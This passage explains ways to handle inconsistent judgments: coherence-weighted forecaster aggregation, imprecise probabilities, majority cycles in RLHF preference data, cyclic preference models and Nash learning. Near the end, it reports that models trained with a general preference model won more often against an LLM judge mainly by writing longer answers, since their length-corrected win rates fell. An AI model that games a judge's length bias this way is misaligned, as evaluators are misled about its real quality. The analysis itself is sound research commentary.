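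The best argument for fitting scores is that it averages out noise, a great deal of which would remain if a developer kept each pair's own percentage. With three replies, HodgeRank estimates the gap between A and B by giving a weight of two thirds to the direct comparison and one third to the indirect comparison through C. If preferences do come from scores and every log-odds figure has an independent error of the same size, the estimate's error variance is two thirds that of the direct comparison alone. With ten replies, all compared with one another, it is one fifth. Lindley and colleagues got the same gain by asking related questions about an energy crisis.

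But the calculation that removes accidental cycles also removes real ones. Ten replies have 45 pairs, each with its own log-odds. Scores can reproduce only 9 independent differences, and the other 36 dimensions of the data are cyclic. If the log-odds were pure noise, the fit would on average discard 80% of their squared size, so a high cyclicity ratio doesn't prove that the cycles are real. When the cyclic part is large, though, Jiang and colleagues see no reason to think that the scores are more informative than the cycles.

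The official who compared sterility, deaths and disabilities gave conflicting answers. Fitting scores to those answers would likewise erase the conflict, which was the only sign that he had two different concerns in mind.

More labels for the same pairs would help distinguish real cycles from noise. If raters are indifferent between two replies, a given reply will win at least seven of ten comparisons about 17% of the time, so a 70% share based on ten labels is weak evidence of a preference. After a thousand labels, the shares will be close to 50% if raters are indifferent and about 70% if there is a real 70% cycle. The fitted scores are equal in both cases. Some newer models, such as the one in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), learn a cyclic part alongside the score, but they also need data that can reveal cycles. HH-RLHF has only two replies per conversation, and a cycle requires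 three. To find one, a developer would have to collect at least three replies to the same prompt and have raters compare each pair many times.

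## Weighting people by how consistent they are

When an analyst coherentizes a judge's probabilities, she learns how far they had to move. Analysts usually ignore this distance and weight all judges equally. Christopher Karvetski, David Mandel, Robert Collins and their colleagues argue that a judge whose answers needed a large correction should get less weight in the group average, because that judge probably knows less than one whose answers needed none.

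Most other ways of finding the better judges in a group require an extra test or records of past forecasts. Collins and colleagues point out that coherence weighting needs only two logically related questions, so an analyst can use it with strangers, even before she knows any outcomes. But it helps only if consistent people tend to be right, which psychologists have long disputed.

### From a distance to a weight

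The incoherence score, ι (iota), is the straight-line distance between a judge's stated probabilities and the nearest coherent ones. Coherentization minimizes the sum of squared differences between the two sets of probabilities, and ι is the square root of that minimum.

Suppose three judges each give the probability that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one or the other was. The first two answers should add up to the third. Ana says 0.9, 0.1 and 1, which is coherent, so her score is 0. Ben says 0.7, 0.3 and 0.85. His first two answers add up to 0.15 more than his third, so the repair moves each answer by 0.05 and his score is 0.087. Clara says 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7. The repair moves each of her answers by 0.1, and her score is 0.173. The repaired probabilities for Armstrong are 0.9 for Ana, 0.65 for Ben and 0.4 for Clara.

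Researchers have used three functions to turn these scores into weights:

- exponential: exp(−βι)
- standardized difference: ((ιmax − ι) / ιmax)^β, where ιmax is the highest score in the group
- rank: (1 / rank)^β, where the most coherent judge has rank 1

The analyst chooses β, which sets how much incoherence reduces a judge's weight. If β is 0, all judges have the same weight. If β is very large, only the most coherent judges count.

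| Weighting | Ana's share | Ben's share | Clara's share | Group's probability for Armstrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.650 |
| Exponential, β = 1 | 36% | 33% | 30% | 0.664 |
| Exponential, β = 10 | 63% | 26% | 11% | 0.779 |
| Standardized difference, β = 1 | 67% | 33% | 0% | 0.817 |
| Rank, β = 1 | 55% | 27% | 18% | 0.741 |

The standardized difference always gives the least coherent judge a weight of zero, even if that judge was only slightly incoherent. In a group of two, the more coherent judge therefore gets all the weight. The rank function ignores how much judges differ in coherence, so the second most coherent judge gets half the weight of the most coherent whether the two are nearly tied or far apart. Collins and colleagues prefer the exponential function, partly because an analyst can make its penalty for incoherence as mild as she likes.

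All three functions are rules of thumb. If judges differed only in the size of their random errors, the best weight for each judge would be the inverse of their error variance. For a set of three answers like Ana's, ι² is an unbiased estimate of that variance, as long as the answers are not close to 0 or 1. But using it directly would give Ana infinite weight, and an estimate from a single set of answers is unreliable. A judge whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 has about an 8% chance of getting an ι below 0.02 by luck.

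### What weighting adds to coherentization

Karvetski and colleagues tried the method on 58 psychology students. For each of 60 general-knowledge topics, the students gave the probability that one answer was true, that it was false, that a rival answer was true, and that one of the two was true. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* reports an improvement of up to 30% over a simple average. This is the combined effect of making each person's answers coherent and then weighting the people.

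Collins and colleagues reanalyzed the students' answers to isolate the second step, weighting. They coherentized everyone's answers, then compared weighted averages with unweighted ones. For every group size from 1 to 100, they drew 1,000 random groups. In the best case, which used the rank function with β = 100 and groups of 100, weighting cut the average error by 21.4%. Most of the benefit came with the first ten judges.

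The 21.4% gain probably overstates the method's benefit. Collins and colleagues measured accuracy by mean absolute error, the average distance between a probability and the truth, which isn't a proper score and rewards exaggeration. Strong weighting often concentrates on judges who are both coherent and certain, so part of the gain may come from their more extreme probabilities. The equally weighted average is also easy to beat on this measure. When every statement is either true or false, the absolute error of an average equals the average of the judges' absolute errors, so an equally weighted group of any size does no better than its average member.

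The simulated groups also contain no more information than the students they were drawn from. Thirty students took part in one version of the experiment and 28 in the other, so a group of 100 includes many of them several times. The standard errors are tiny because Collins and colleagues drew so many groups, and don't show how much the result would change with different students.

The second dataset in the reanalysis came from four experiments, with 2,858 participants in total, about two species of turtle on an imaginary island. Participants learned some of the probabilities connecting species with genes and had to work out the others. For example, if 30% of the turtles are Bayosians, and a gene variant occurs in 80% of Bayosians and 20% of the other species, then the share of all turtles with the variant must be 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. Weighting cut the mean absolute error by up to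 38.0%, using the standardized difference with β = 10 and groups of 100. Boldness is less of a worry here because the right answers were themselves probabilities. But the task ties accuracy to coherence by design. Someone who accepts the first three figures and puts the last at 0.5 is both incoherent and wrong, because those three figures determine the right answer.

The largest test covered the 2008 US presidential election, with nearly half a million estimates from about 16,000 judges. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* also isolates the effect of weighting by comparing weighted with unweighted coherentization, and the weighted forecasts were significantly more accurate. However, the weights were based on two signs of credibility, a judge's incoherence and the judge's distance from the group's consensus, and the second has nothing to do with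 logic.

*Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* (2019) reported more mixed results. Coherentization improved accuracy every time. Weighting could improve it further, but how much depended on the weighting function and on whether judges gave probabilities directly or compared how likely two things were. Weighting also helped more on the questions used to set the weights than on unrelated ones.

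Coherence weighting didn't help in an experiment with 50 British intelligence analysts. They read about a detainee from a region with four tribes, learned how large each tribe was and how common 12 traits were in it, and then gave the probability that he belonged to each. The four answers should have added up to 1, but the average total was about 1.65. The researchers compared the answers with those from Bayes' theorem, assuming that the traits were independent within each tribe. Coherentization cut the mean absolute error from 0.23 to 0.15. Averaging all 50 analysts' repaired answers with equal weights cut it to 0.09, and weighting them by coherence instead did slightly worse.

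One explanation is that the analysts were given all the relevant facts, so you couldn't tell from their coherence who knew more. The consistency check was also too easy to pass. An analyst who ignored all the evidence and gave each tribe 0.25 would have been perfectly coherent, with an error of 0.135, slightly lower than the average analyst's error even after coherentization. On the turtle island, the coherence rules involved the evidence, so people usually had to use it to pass.

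### Whether consistent people are more accurate

Wright and colleagues (1994) gave a reason to doubt this kind of weighting before anyone tried it on large groups. They had 35 students forecast matches in the 1989 World Snooker Championship and, according to Collins and colleagues, concluded that differences in coherence between people might not predict accuracy.

Collins and colleagues reply that such experiments were too small. With 35 people, a true correlation of 0.2 would reach statistical significance only about a fifth of the time. They also object that accuracy and coherence were measured differently. The accuracy score squared each error, but the coherence score averaged the raw errors, so errors in opposite directions could cancel. A student whose answers added up to 1.2 on one match and 0.8 on the next would look perfectly coherent.

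In *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*, Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022) differ from Collins and colleagues and interpret the snooker results as some evidence that coherence and accuracy are linked. They report correlations of 0.22, 0.39 and 0.39 between accuracy and three measures of coherence. Two of these are hard to interpret because the coherence and accuracy scores came from the same answers. Perfectly accurate answers are always coherent, so random noise alone can lower both scores together. When Zhu and colleagues simulated students who answered at random, those two measures still gave correlations of 0.19 and 0.24. The third gave zero, compared with 0.39 for the real students. If their model of probability judgment is right, the experiment had a 75% to 94% chance of detecting a link, depending on the measure, so it may not have been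 as weak as Collins and colleagues suggest.

Zhu and colleagues avoided the problem of shared answers by measuring coherence on one set of questions and accuracy on another. They recruited 45 people who had never played poker, 37 who had played a little and 186 experts from a forum for professional players. Each estimated how often various three-card combinations would turn up in 1,000 deals from a shuffled pack, with a minute per question to discourage calculation. One set of questions asked how often all three cards would share a suit (about 5% of deals), exactly two would (about 55%) and all three would differ (about 40%). The incoherence score was the gap between 1 and the sum of a participant's three answers, expressed as proportions.

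There were six such sets, three about cards and three about colored balls with the same underlying probabilities. Pairing the coherence of each set with the accuracy of every other set gave 30 correlations for each group. Of these, 25 were significantly positive for the novices, 16 for the amateurs and 27 for the experts, and none was significantly negative. The experts were more coherent and more accurate than the other two groups, but the link between coherence and accuracy also appeared among novices, and it hardly changed when Zhu and colleagues adjusted for how much each person had played recently.

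They also looked at a survey of 125 professional economists about the risks of prostate cancer, in which the correlation between coherence and accuracy was −0.06. Their model predicted a correlation of only 0.09 for those questions, and a 21% chance that the survey would detect it, so the result is weak evidence for or against a link between coherence and accuracy.

The poker experiment is the best evidence that coherent people are more accurate, though it covers one narrow kind of question with known answers. Zhu and colleagues explain the link with the Bayesian sampler, supposing that some people imagine or recall more cases than others, which makes their answers both more accurate and more coherent. On that account, accuracy and coherence both depend on effort or mental capacity, and coherence doesn't cause accuracy. Somebody who learned to make her probabilities add up without thinking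 any harder would become more coherent but not much more accurate.

### Superforecasters

In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) started with people already known to be accurate. These superforecasters were the top 2% of participants each year in a series of geopolitical forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Mellers and colleagues gave reasoning problems to superforecasters, ordinary forecasters from the same tournaments, and undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania.

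In one problem, a jar has 10 chocolate-chip cookies and 30 plain ones, and a second jar has 20 of each. Someone picks a jar at random and takes out a plain cookie. The chance that it came from the first jar is 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.5), or 0.6. The table gives the share of each group that came within one percentage point of the right answer on this problem and four others like it.

| Problem | Superforecasters (67) | Regular forecasters (90) | Undergraduates (186) |
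|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked engine part | 46% | 19% | 6% |
| Die and urns | 34% | 13% | 5% |
| Breast cancer test | 40% | 18% | 11% |
| Cookies | 55% | 28% | 28% |
| HIV test | 78% | 49% | 44% |

The superforecasters did better on every problem, but they were far from perfect, and those who got a problem wrong were usually about as far off as anyone else. In an earlier survey, 77% of them chose the more informative of two medical tests, against 63% of regular forecasters and 54% of undergraduates. In a harder task about which evidence to collect, 41% of superforecasters chose well, against 36% and 32%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

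These differences are large, but the groups were chosen for being very different. Superforecasters had higher intelligence scores than the average forecaster and had worked in teams that shared information. Either factor could have improved both their forecasts and their answers to textbook problems. The results also don't show that coherence can separate good forecasters from average ones within an ordinary panel, which is what an analyst would use it for.

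Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025), in *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*, developed a questionnaire on the rules of probability, such as how the chance of two events both happening relates to the chance of each. In three forecasting tournaments with rewards for accuracy, people who scored higher on it made more accurate forecasts. Scores on the questionnaire also predicted accuracy better than any other personal characteristic the researchers measured.

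### Why coherence might signal knowledge

Collins and colleagues propose two ways coherence could be linked to accuracy. In the causal one, people need the rules of probability to reach the right answer. The turtle island problem is the purest case, because anyone who applied Bayes' theorem to the given figures would be coherent and correct.

The diagnostic route uses coherence to identify the people who know the answer, whether or not they understand probability. Someone who knows that Armstrong was the first person on the moon will assign a probability of 1 to Armstrong, 0 to Aldrin, and 1 to "Armstrong or Aldrin". Her answers are coherent because they are true, even if she never noticed that the questions were connected.

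An analyst relying on the causal route should make the connections between questions obvious, since anything that helps people to be coherent should also help them to be accurate, but one relying on the diagnostic route should hide them. Karvetski and colleagues put the related statements next to each other in one version of their experiment. In the other, students answered one statement from each of the 60 topics before returning to any of them. Weighting worked much better with the statements spread out. In simulated groups of two, it beat equal weighting at least 82% of the time when the statements were spread out and at least 59% of the time when they were together. It beat equal weighting in every simulated group once there were 11 members with the statements spread out, or 27 with them together.

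Suppose that 20 out of 100 judges know an answer and the rest are guessing. If the related questions are far apart, perhaps only 10 of the 80 guessers will be coherent by chance, so two-thirds of the coherent judges will know the answer. If the questions are side by side, perhaps 60 of the guessers will notice the connection and make their numbers consistent, so only a quarter of the coherent judges will know the answer. Announcing the weighting in advance could have a similar effect, because judges who want more influence would have a reason to check that their numbers are consistent.

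This also explains why coherence on one topic predicts little about accuracy on another. Collins and colleagues weighted students on each topic by their average incoherence on the other 59, which helped slightly when related statements were spread out and barely at all when they were together. If incoherence mainly reflected general carelessness, the average over 59 topics should have predicted accuracy much better than incoherence on a single topic. It predicted accuracy worse, so incoherence seems to reflect mostly whether a student knows the particular fact.

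The link between coherence and accuracy should carry over better between tasks that need the same skill. On the turtle island, incoherence in one type of probability helped predict accuracy in another, though less well than incoherence in the answers being averaged. The six sets of poker questions were also closely related. Ho and colleagues' questionnaire covered no current events, but forecasting requires combining probabilities as well as knowing facts, so a test of the first skill could predict part of forecasters' success.

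### When strong weighting hurts

People who are certain but wrong can be as coherent as people who know the answer. Suppose Dan joins Ana, Ben and Clara, certain that Aldrin was the first man on the moon. His answers of 0, 1 and 1 are coherent. With equal weights, the group's probability for Armstrong is 0.488. The exponential function lowers it to 0.479 with β = 10 and to 0.450 with β = 100, which gives Ana and Dan nearly all the weight. Among the students in Karvetski and colleagues' experiment, people who were coherent and certain were usually right. Raising β therefore reduced the average error, but it slightly reduced the share of groups that did better than an equally weighted average.

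People can also be coherent without knowing anything about the question. Many use 0.5 to mean "I don't know", and someone who gives 0.5 to both a statement and its negation passes the check. Karvetski and colleagues found that weighting worked better when they ignored this pair and checked only whether the probabilities of the two rival answers added up to the probability of "one or the other". Someone who answers 0.5 to all three has an incoherence score of 0.289, which is higher than Clara's.

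On the turtle island, four of the 2,858 participants answered 0.5 to everything. Their answers were coherent, since 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, but their average error was about 0.25. With β = 100, these participants made groups of 100 less accurate than groups of 25 in one version of the task. If one participant in 350 answers this way, a random group of 25 has a 7% chance of including one, and a group of 100 has a 25% chance. The weighted groups were still more accurate than equally weighted ones.

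Collins and colleagues suggest using about 10 to 25 judges if the weighting is strong, and a more moderate β for larger groups. An analyst can also look for people who give the same answer to every question, although some of them may have good reason to be uncertain. Asking some questions twice would also help, because a person who knows the answer should repeat it.

Strong weighting gives up some of the benefit of averaging, even when it picks good judges. With the exponential function and β = 10, Ana, Ben and Clara get 63%, 26% and 11% of the weight. If their errors were independent and equally large, the weighted average would be about as noisy as an equal average of two people. To improve on an equal average of all three, Ana has to be better informed than the others by enough to make up for the extra noise.

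### Well-informed people who contradict themselves

Suppose Eva remembers watching Armstrong step onto the moon, but answers the third question carelessly. She says 0.9, 0.1 and 0.7. Frank knows only that it was one of the two men, and says 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Eva knows more, but her answers are incoherent and Frank's are coherent, so the exponential function with β = 10 gives her only 15% of the weight. Coherentization lowers her probability for Armstrong from 0.9 to 0.8. The weighted average of her 0.8 and Frank's 0.5 is 0.545, compared with 0.65 if they were weighted equally.

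Spreading the questions out can produce more cases like Eva's. Someone who is unsure at first but remembers the landing halfway through the session will answer the later questions differently. Her answers will then get less weight because they conflict, even though the conflict arose because she now knows more.

The loss could be systematic in fields where people who know more are not more coherent. Zhu and colleagues cite a study of physicians in which those with more expertise gave more accurate estimates but were no more coherent. Coherence weighting would have given these experts no more influence than their less accurate colleagues.

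## Keeping the inconsistency in the model

The repairs described so far produce one probability for each event or one score for each reply. If a forecaster gives 0.6 for an event and 0.3 for its negation, a repair can change the event's probability to 0.65. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a repair can give all three replies the same score. Some researchers think these results go beyond what the forecaster and raters said. They use models that can represent inconsistent judgments without changing them, by giving a range of probabilities for an event or a separate prediction for each pair of replies.

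### Buying prices and selling prices

The Dutch book against the forecaster worked because she had to sell bets at her stated probabilities. Nau (1981), in *Coherent Assessment of Subjective Probability*, instead lets a person name two prices for each bet. She will buy at the lower price, called her lower probability for the event, and sell at the higher price, called her upper probability. Between the two prices, she neither buys nor sells.

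Suppose 0.6 and 0.3 are both buying prices. The forecaster pays $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens and $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if it doesn't. One ticket must pay out, so she gains $10. She gives the event a probability of at least 0.6 and its negation at least 0.3, so her probability for the event is between 0.6 and 0.7.

If someone says 0.6 for an event and 0.6 for its negation, both numbers can be her selling prices for tickets that pay $100 if they win. She collects $120 for the two tickets and pays out $100, and the event has a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. The numbers can't both be buying prices, because she would pay $120 for tickets that return $100.

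Nau proves that a set of buying and selling prices allows no Dutch book if and only if some probability distribution fits within all the price ranges. Cedric Smith and Peter Walley developed a version, described in Nau (1999), *The Aggregation of Imprecise Probabilities*, in which the forecaster's opinion is the whole set of distributions that fit. This version gives up the axiom of completeness, which requires her to rank any two bets or be indifferent between them. She can therefore decline to take either side of a bet on the event at 0.65.

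Ranges for related events can also narrow one another. In the earlier weather example, someone gave warm weather a probability of 0.8, rain 0.7, and both together 0.4, and no distribution matched all three numbers. They are compatible as lower probabilities. But if warm weather has a probability of at least 0.8 and rain at least 0.7, both together must have a probability of at least 0.5, so the first two answers raise the overly cautious 0.4 to 0.5.

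An analyst can't safely turn ordinary forecasts into bounds afterwards, because the result depends on which kind of bound the forecaster meant. The election forecaster gave candidate A 0.4, candidate B 0.3, and "A or B" 0.9. If these are lower probabilities, A's probability is between 0.4 and 0.7. If they are upper probabilities, it is between 0 and 0.4. Both readings are consistent, so only the forecaster can say which one she meant.

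### How far the prices have to give

The search for a Dutch book is a linear program, and every linear program has a paired problem called its dual. Nau shows that the dual here is the search for a probability distribution that fits the forecaster's prices. Solving one solves the other, so the computer returns either a set of bets that guarantees the bettor a profit or a distribution that shows there is none.

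When no distribution fits the forecaster's prices, a second program finds the smallest cut she could take from every bet, as a bookmaker does, to remove the sure loss. With prices of 0.6 for an event and 0.3 for its negation, that cut is 0.05. She then buys the event at 0.55 and sells it at 0.65, and buys the negation at 0.25 and sells it at 0.35. The only probability for the event that fits both ranges is 0.65, which is also the nearest coherent answer by squared distance. If she doubles the cut to 0.1, the program returns a range instead, because every probability from 0.6 to 0.7 fits.

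The method also handles conditional probabilities, which were hard to repair with squared distance because they made the coherent set curved. Nau treats "A given B" as a bet that the two sides call off if B doesn't happen, and measures each error by the bet's expected payoff, which keeps the problem linear. He tried this on an example from Lindley and colleagues, in which a judge gives four exclusive and exhaustive outcomes probabilities of 0.33, 0.27, 0.23 and 0.12, which add up to 0.95. Given that the fourth doesn't happen, she gives the first three 0.41, 0.31 and 0.28. The program returns 0.343, 0.282, 0.243 and 0.133 for the four outcomes and 0.395, 0.325 and 0.280 for the conditional probabilities, and all seven are now consistent with each other.

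Nau suggests that the forecaster vary how much she trusts each answer and look at the alternatives until she is satisfied, rather than accept such a solution automatically. He also points out that a set of answers may be coherent only by luck, so it's worth asking how precise even coherent answers are.

### Decisions that a range leaves open

A range of probabilities isn't always enough to make a decision. Suppose a shopkeeper can pay to protect her stock against a flood that would otherwise cost her $100, and the flood's probability is between 0.6 and 0.7. If protection costs $50, she should buy it whichever probability in the range is right. If it costs $65, she should buy it at 0.68 but not at 0.62, so the range doesn't determine which choice is better. Minimizing squared distance would have given her 0.65, at which the two choices cost the same on average. A range is also harder to check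 against outcomes, because a Brier score requires a single probability.

Pooling makes the problem worse. If one expert says 0.6 to 0.7 and another says 0.3 to 0.4, a range that includes both opinions runs from 0.3 to 0.7. Adding experts can only widen this range, so the least informative opinions dominate. If we instead keep only the probabilities that every expert accepts, adding experts can only shrink the range, and in this example nothing is left because the two experts' ranges don't overlap.

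Nau proposes that experts also state how much of a fixed stake they would risk at each price. They can then offer a narrow range for small bets and a wide one for large bets. In one of his examples, one expert gives an event an upper probability of 0.4 while another gives it a lower probability of 0.5. With ordinary ranges, no probability satisfies both. With limited stakes, a bettor who exploits the disagreement can guarantee herself only 5% of the experts' combined stake, and the analyst still has a pooled opinion to work with. But people who can't state exact probabilities may not be able to state exact bounds either, or an exact stake for each bound.

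Probability ranges were not popular even among Bayesians when Nau wrote in 1981, partly because they are harder to calculate with than a distribution over possible probabilities. They seem most useful for an analyst who wants to know whether the contradiction matters to a decision. If the same action is best at every probability in the range, she doesn't need to repair anything.

### Majority cycles from consistent rankings

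In Condorcet's paradox, three raters each rank three replies consistently, but their majority preferences form a cycle. In one example, *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) writes each choice as 1 or −1 and averages the results.

| Comparison | First rater (A, B, C) | Second rater (B, C, A) | Third rater (C, A, B) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1/3 |
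| B over C | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1/3 |
| C over A | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

The cycle depends on recording only which reply won. The first rater places A two steps above C, but this counts the same as a win by one step. If the raters reported steps, "C over A" would be −2, 1 and 1, which average to zero, and the other two comparisons would also average to zero. When each rater's strengths of preference are differences between scores, the average strengths are differences between average scores, so they can't form a cycle. Developers who reduce ratings to wins and losses before training can therefore create cycles that weren't in the ratings.

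*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, if there are no ties, a reward model can always give the higher score to the reply most raters prefer if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. The scores don't have to match the percentage of raters who prefer each reply, so the result covers every kind of score, not just the Bradley-Terry model.

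No scores fit a cycle, which proves one direction. Conversely, if there is no cycle, some reply must beat all the others. Otherwise we could start at any reply, keep moving to one that beats the current one, and eventually return to an earlier reply, which would be a cycle. We can give the unbeaten reply the highest score, set it aside, and repeat with the rest.

When raters have compared every pair, checking for cycles of three is enough to tell whether there are any cycles. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one.

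### How often the majority contradicts itself

Liu, Long and colleagues also prove that a majority cycle becomes nearly certain as the number of replies grows. With at least three raters and n replies, the probability of a cycle is at least 1 − c₁·exp(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants.

If three raters rank three replies at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or 5.6%, produce a cycle. Thirty replies can be split into ten separate sets of three, and the chance that at least one set forms a cycle is 44%. With 300 replies it is 99.7%. Counting the other ways to choose three replies would raise both chances.

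The theorem assumes that every rater has a strict ranking of all the replies and that these rankings are drawn independently from the same distribution. In the simplest version, every ranking is equally likely, so no reply is better than any other. A more general version uses the Luce model, in which each reply has a positive weight. A rater picks each reply as the favorite with probability proportional to its weight, then picks second place from the remaining replies in the same way, and so on. The weights must stay between two fixed limits no matter how many replies there are.

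The Luce model weakens the case against reward models. In this model, a randomly chosen rater prefers reply i to reply j with probability λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), where λᵢ and λⱼ are the replies' weights. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with the logarithm of each weight as the reply's score. A reward model can therefore represent the population's preferences exactly, and the cycles come from asking a small panel of raters.

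Suppose replies A, B and C have weights of 3, 2 and 1, so that 60% of the population prefers A to B, 67% prefers B to C, and 75% prefers A to C. A panel of three raters will still produce a majority cycle one time in 30, but a panel of 1,001 almost never will. In the theorem, the panel stays the same size as the number of replies grows, so more and more replies are too close for the panel to separate. Such cycles are noise, and a reward model should average them away.

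Cycles would matter more in a large population made up of groups with different stable rankings, like the three in Condorcet's paradox, and the Luce model can't describe such a population. Liu, Long and colleagues simulated such populations by generating random mixes of people holding the six possible rankings of three replies, and about 6% of the mixes gave a majority cycle. They treated every mix as equally likely, which may not match real opinions. Still, the result suggests that lasting cycles among any three replies are possible but uncommon.

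### Models that can represent a cycle

A general preference model directly predicts which of two replies a rater would prefer. The simplest kind takes both replies as input and estimates the chance that a rater would prefer the first. It can learn any pattern of preferences, but it needs a separate prediction for every pair, and its prediction can change if the replies swap places.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems by giving each reply a list of numbers instead of one score. In the smallest version, the list has two numbers, which place the reply at a point on a circle. Let θ be the reply's angle. The log-odds of preferring i to j are

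λ · sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

where λ depends on the prompt and sets how strong the preferences are. Swapping i and j changes the sign, as it should. If A is at 0 degrees, B at 120 and C at 240, each reply beats the next one around the circle by the same amount. With λ = 0.98, raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A 70% of the time each, which is the cycle that a single score could only represent as three ties. The model reads each reply once, and the comparisons are then cheap arithmetic.

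Larger versions use several circles and add up the results. Zhang and colleagues prove that with enough circles the model can represent any pattern of pairwise preferences. They also built four sets of artificial cycles, for example by preferring the more honest reply in one comparison and the more helpful one in another. Their model predicted all of these preferences correctly, while Bradley-Terry models got between 50% and 63% right.

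Ordinary rankings can be awkward for this kind of model. Suppose a fourth reply beats A, B and C. On a single circle, a reply beats only those less than 180 degrees ahead of it, and no half of the circle contains all three. A second circle makes room for the fourth reply, but *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* proves that for any fixed number of circles there is some cycle that leaves no room for a reply that beats all its members. The method it proposes adds an ordinary score:

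log-odds of i over j = r(i) − r(j) + cyclic part

A high enough score lets the fourth reply beat the others regardless of the cycle among them. HodgeRank separates scores from cycles after the comparisons are collected, while this model learns both during training.

In practice, the model doesn't fully separate the ranking from the cycles. The cyclic part is free of any ranking only if the replies' positions average out to the center of the circle. In one trained model they averaged (0.13, −0.51), so the cyclic part also included some of the ranking. A developer therefore can't use the size of the cyclic part to measure how cyclic people's preferences are.

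### Training as a game between two players

A general preference model doesn't assign scores for the AI system to maximize, so training needs a different goal. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) defines that goal as the solution to a game. Each of two players chooses a policy, which sets the probability of giving each possible reply, and tries to produce a reply that raters would prefer to the other player's. The solution is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Voting theorists had studied the same idea decades earlier, and *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) gives its older names, the minimax winner and the von Neumann winner.

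Take the 70% cycle again, and suppose a policy gives replies A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. Its chances of winning are

- against A: 0.5 + 0.2(c − b)
- against B: 0.5 + 0.2(a − c)
- against C: 0.5 + 0.2(b − a)

The policy avoids losing to any of the three replies only if c is at least b, a is at least c, and b is at least a. So a, b and c must be equal, and the solution gives each reply a third of the time. A policy that always gave A would lose to C in 70% of comparisons.

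Munos and colleagues argue that such a mix suits a divided public better than a single reply does. In their example, one group always prefers B to A, a second prefers A to C, and a third prefers C to B. Each group is indifferent about the other pairs. If the first group is slightly smaller than the others (30.3% against 34.8% each), A gets the highest Bradley-Terry score, so a system that only maximizes the score always gives A. If the first group is slightly larger, the system always gives B. The Nash policy barely changes between the two cases. In the first, it gives A 34.8% of the time, B 34.8% and C 30.3%.

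However, developers rarely maximize the score alone. They usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which softens the jump. In the example, A's score is only about 0.06 higher than B's. With a penalty weight of 0.1, a system that initially gave A and B equally often would end up giving A about 1.8 times as often as B.

The Nash policy does not protect minorities in general either. Liu, Long and colleagues prove that, without ties, it always gives the same reply, rather than mixing several, whenever a majority prefers that reply to each of the others. In the earlier example of a chatbot for college applicants, 80% of users preferred a reply without information about grants for low-income students. With only those two replies to choose from, the Nash policy would leave the information out every time, even if only 51% of users preferred that.

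Repeatedly training the system to beat its latest version may not find the solution, because the system could move from A to C, from C to B, and from B back to A without settling. One remedy is to average all the past versions, but storing many large models takes a lot of memory. Nash-MD, the algorithm from Munos and colleagues, instead has the system play against a blend of its current version and the starting model. They prove that the latest version then approaches the solution of the game with an added penalty for moving away from the starting model. The proof covers a simplified setting in which training can set every reply's probability directly.

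Munos and colleagues tested Nash-MD on summaries of online posts, with a large language model as the judge. The six versions beat a system trained with a reward model in 28.4% to 59.8% of comparisons, depending on the blend. The researchers say they didn't intend these experiments to show that either approach is better, partly because the preference model and the reward model could differ in quality.

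### What the benchmark gains measure

General preference models have done better than Bradley-Terry models on tests of picking the reply that people preferred. Both comparisons below use the same two base models, with 2 and 8 billion parameters. The figure given for the general preference model is the best among the sizes each team tried.

| Benchmark and model size | Bradley-Terry | General preference model | Score plus cyclic part |
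|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, 2 billion | 74.85 | 82.29 | — |
| RewardBench, 8 billion | 90.56 | 91.90 | — |
| RewardBench 2, 2 billion | 55.93 | 56.40 | 57.63 |
| RewardBench 2, 8 billion | 70.10 | 70.08 | 70.95 |

The first two rows come from Zhang and colleagues and the last two from *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*. The smaller model's seven-point lead on RewardBench shrinks to half a point on the newer RewardBench 2. The gains are also weak evidence that the models capture cycles. RewardBench tests whether a model can pick the better of two replies, and two replies can't form a cycle. RewardBench 2 mostly tests whether it can pick the best of four, which is also possible with a single score for each reply. The gains may simply come from a list of numbers giving the model more ways to fit the data.

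The case for the added cyclic part rests partly on results in Ties, a RewardBench 2 category where several answers are equally correct. The larger model scores 74.51 there, against 73.53 for Bradley-Terry. All the scores in this category differ by multiples of about 0.98 points, as they would with 102 questions, so the lead is probably a single question. In one configuration of the larger model, removing a constraint from the design raised the overall average by 0.58 points, more than half of the method's best lead over Bradley-Terry at that size.

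Zhang and colleagues also used their general preference model to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tested the result on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. The ordinary win rate rose in every setting. Language model judges tend to favor long answers, so the benchmark also reports a win rate that corrects for length. After three rounds of training, this corrected rate was lower with the general preference model in every case.

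| Training method and size of preference model | Corrected win rate, Bradley-Terry | Corrected win rate, general preference model | Increase in answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, 2 billion | 40.01% | 36.06% | 17% |
| SPPO, 8 billion | 42.55% | 39.45% | 22% |
| GPO, 2 billion | 42.21% | 37.74% | 20% |
| GPO, 8 billion | 40.37% | 38.98% | 65% |

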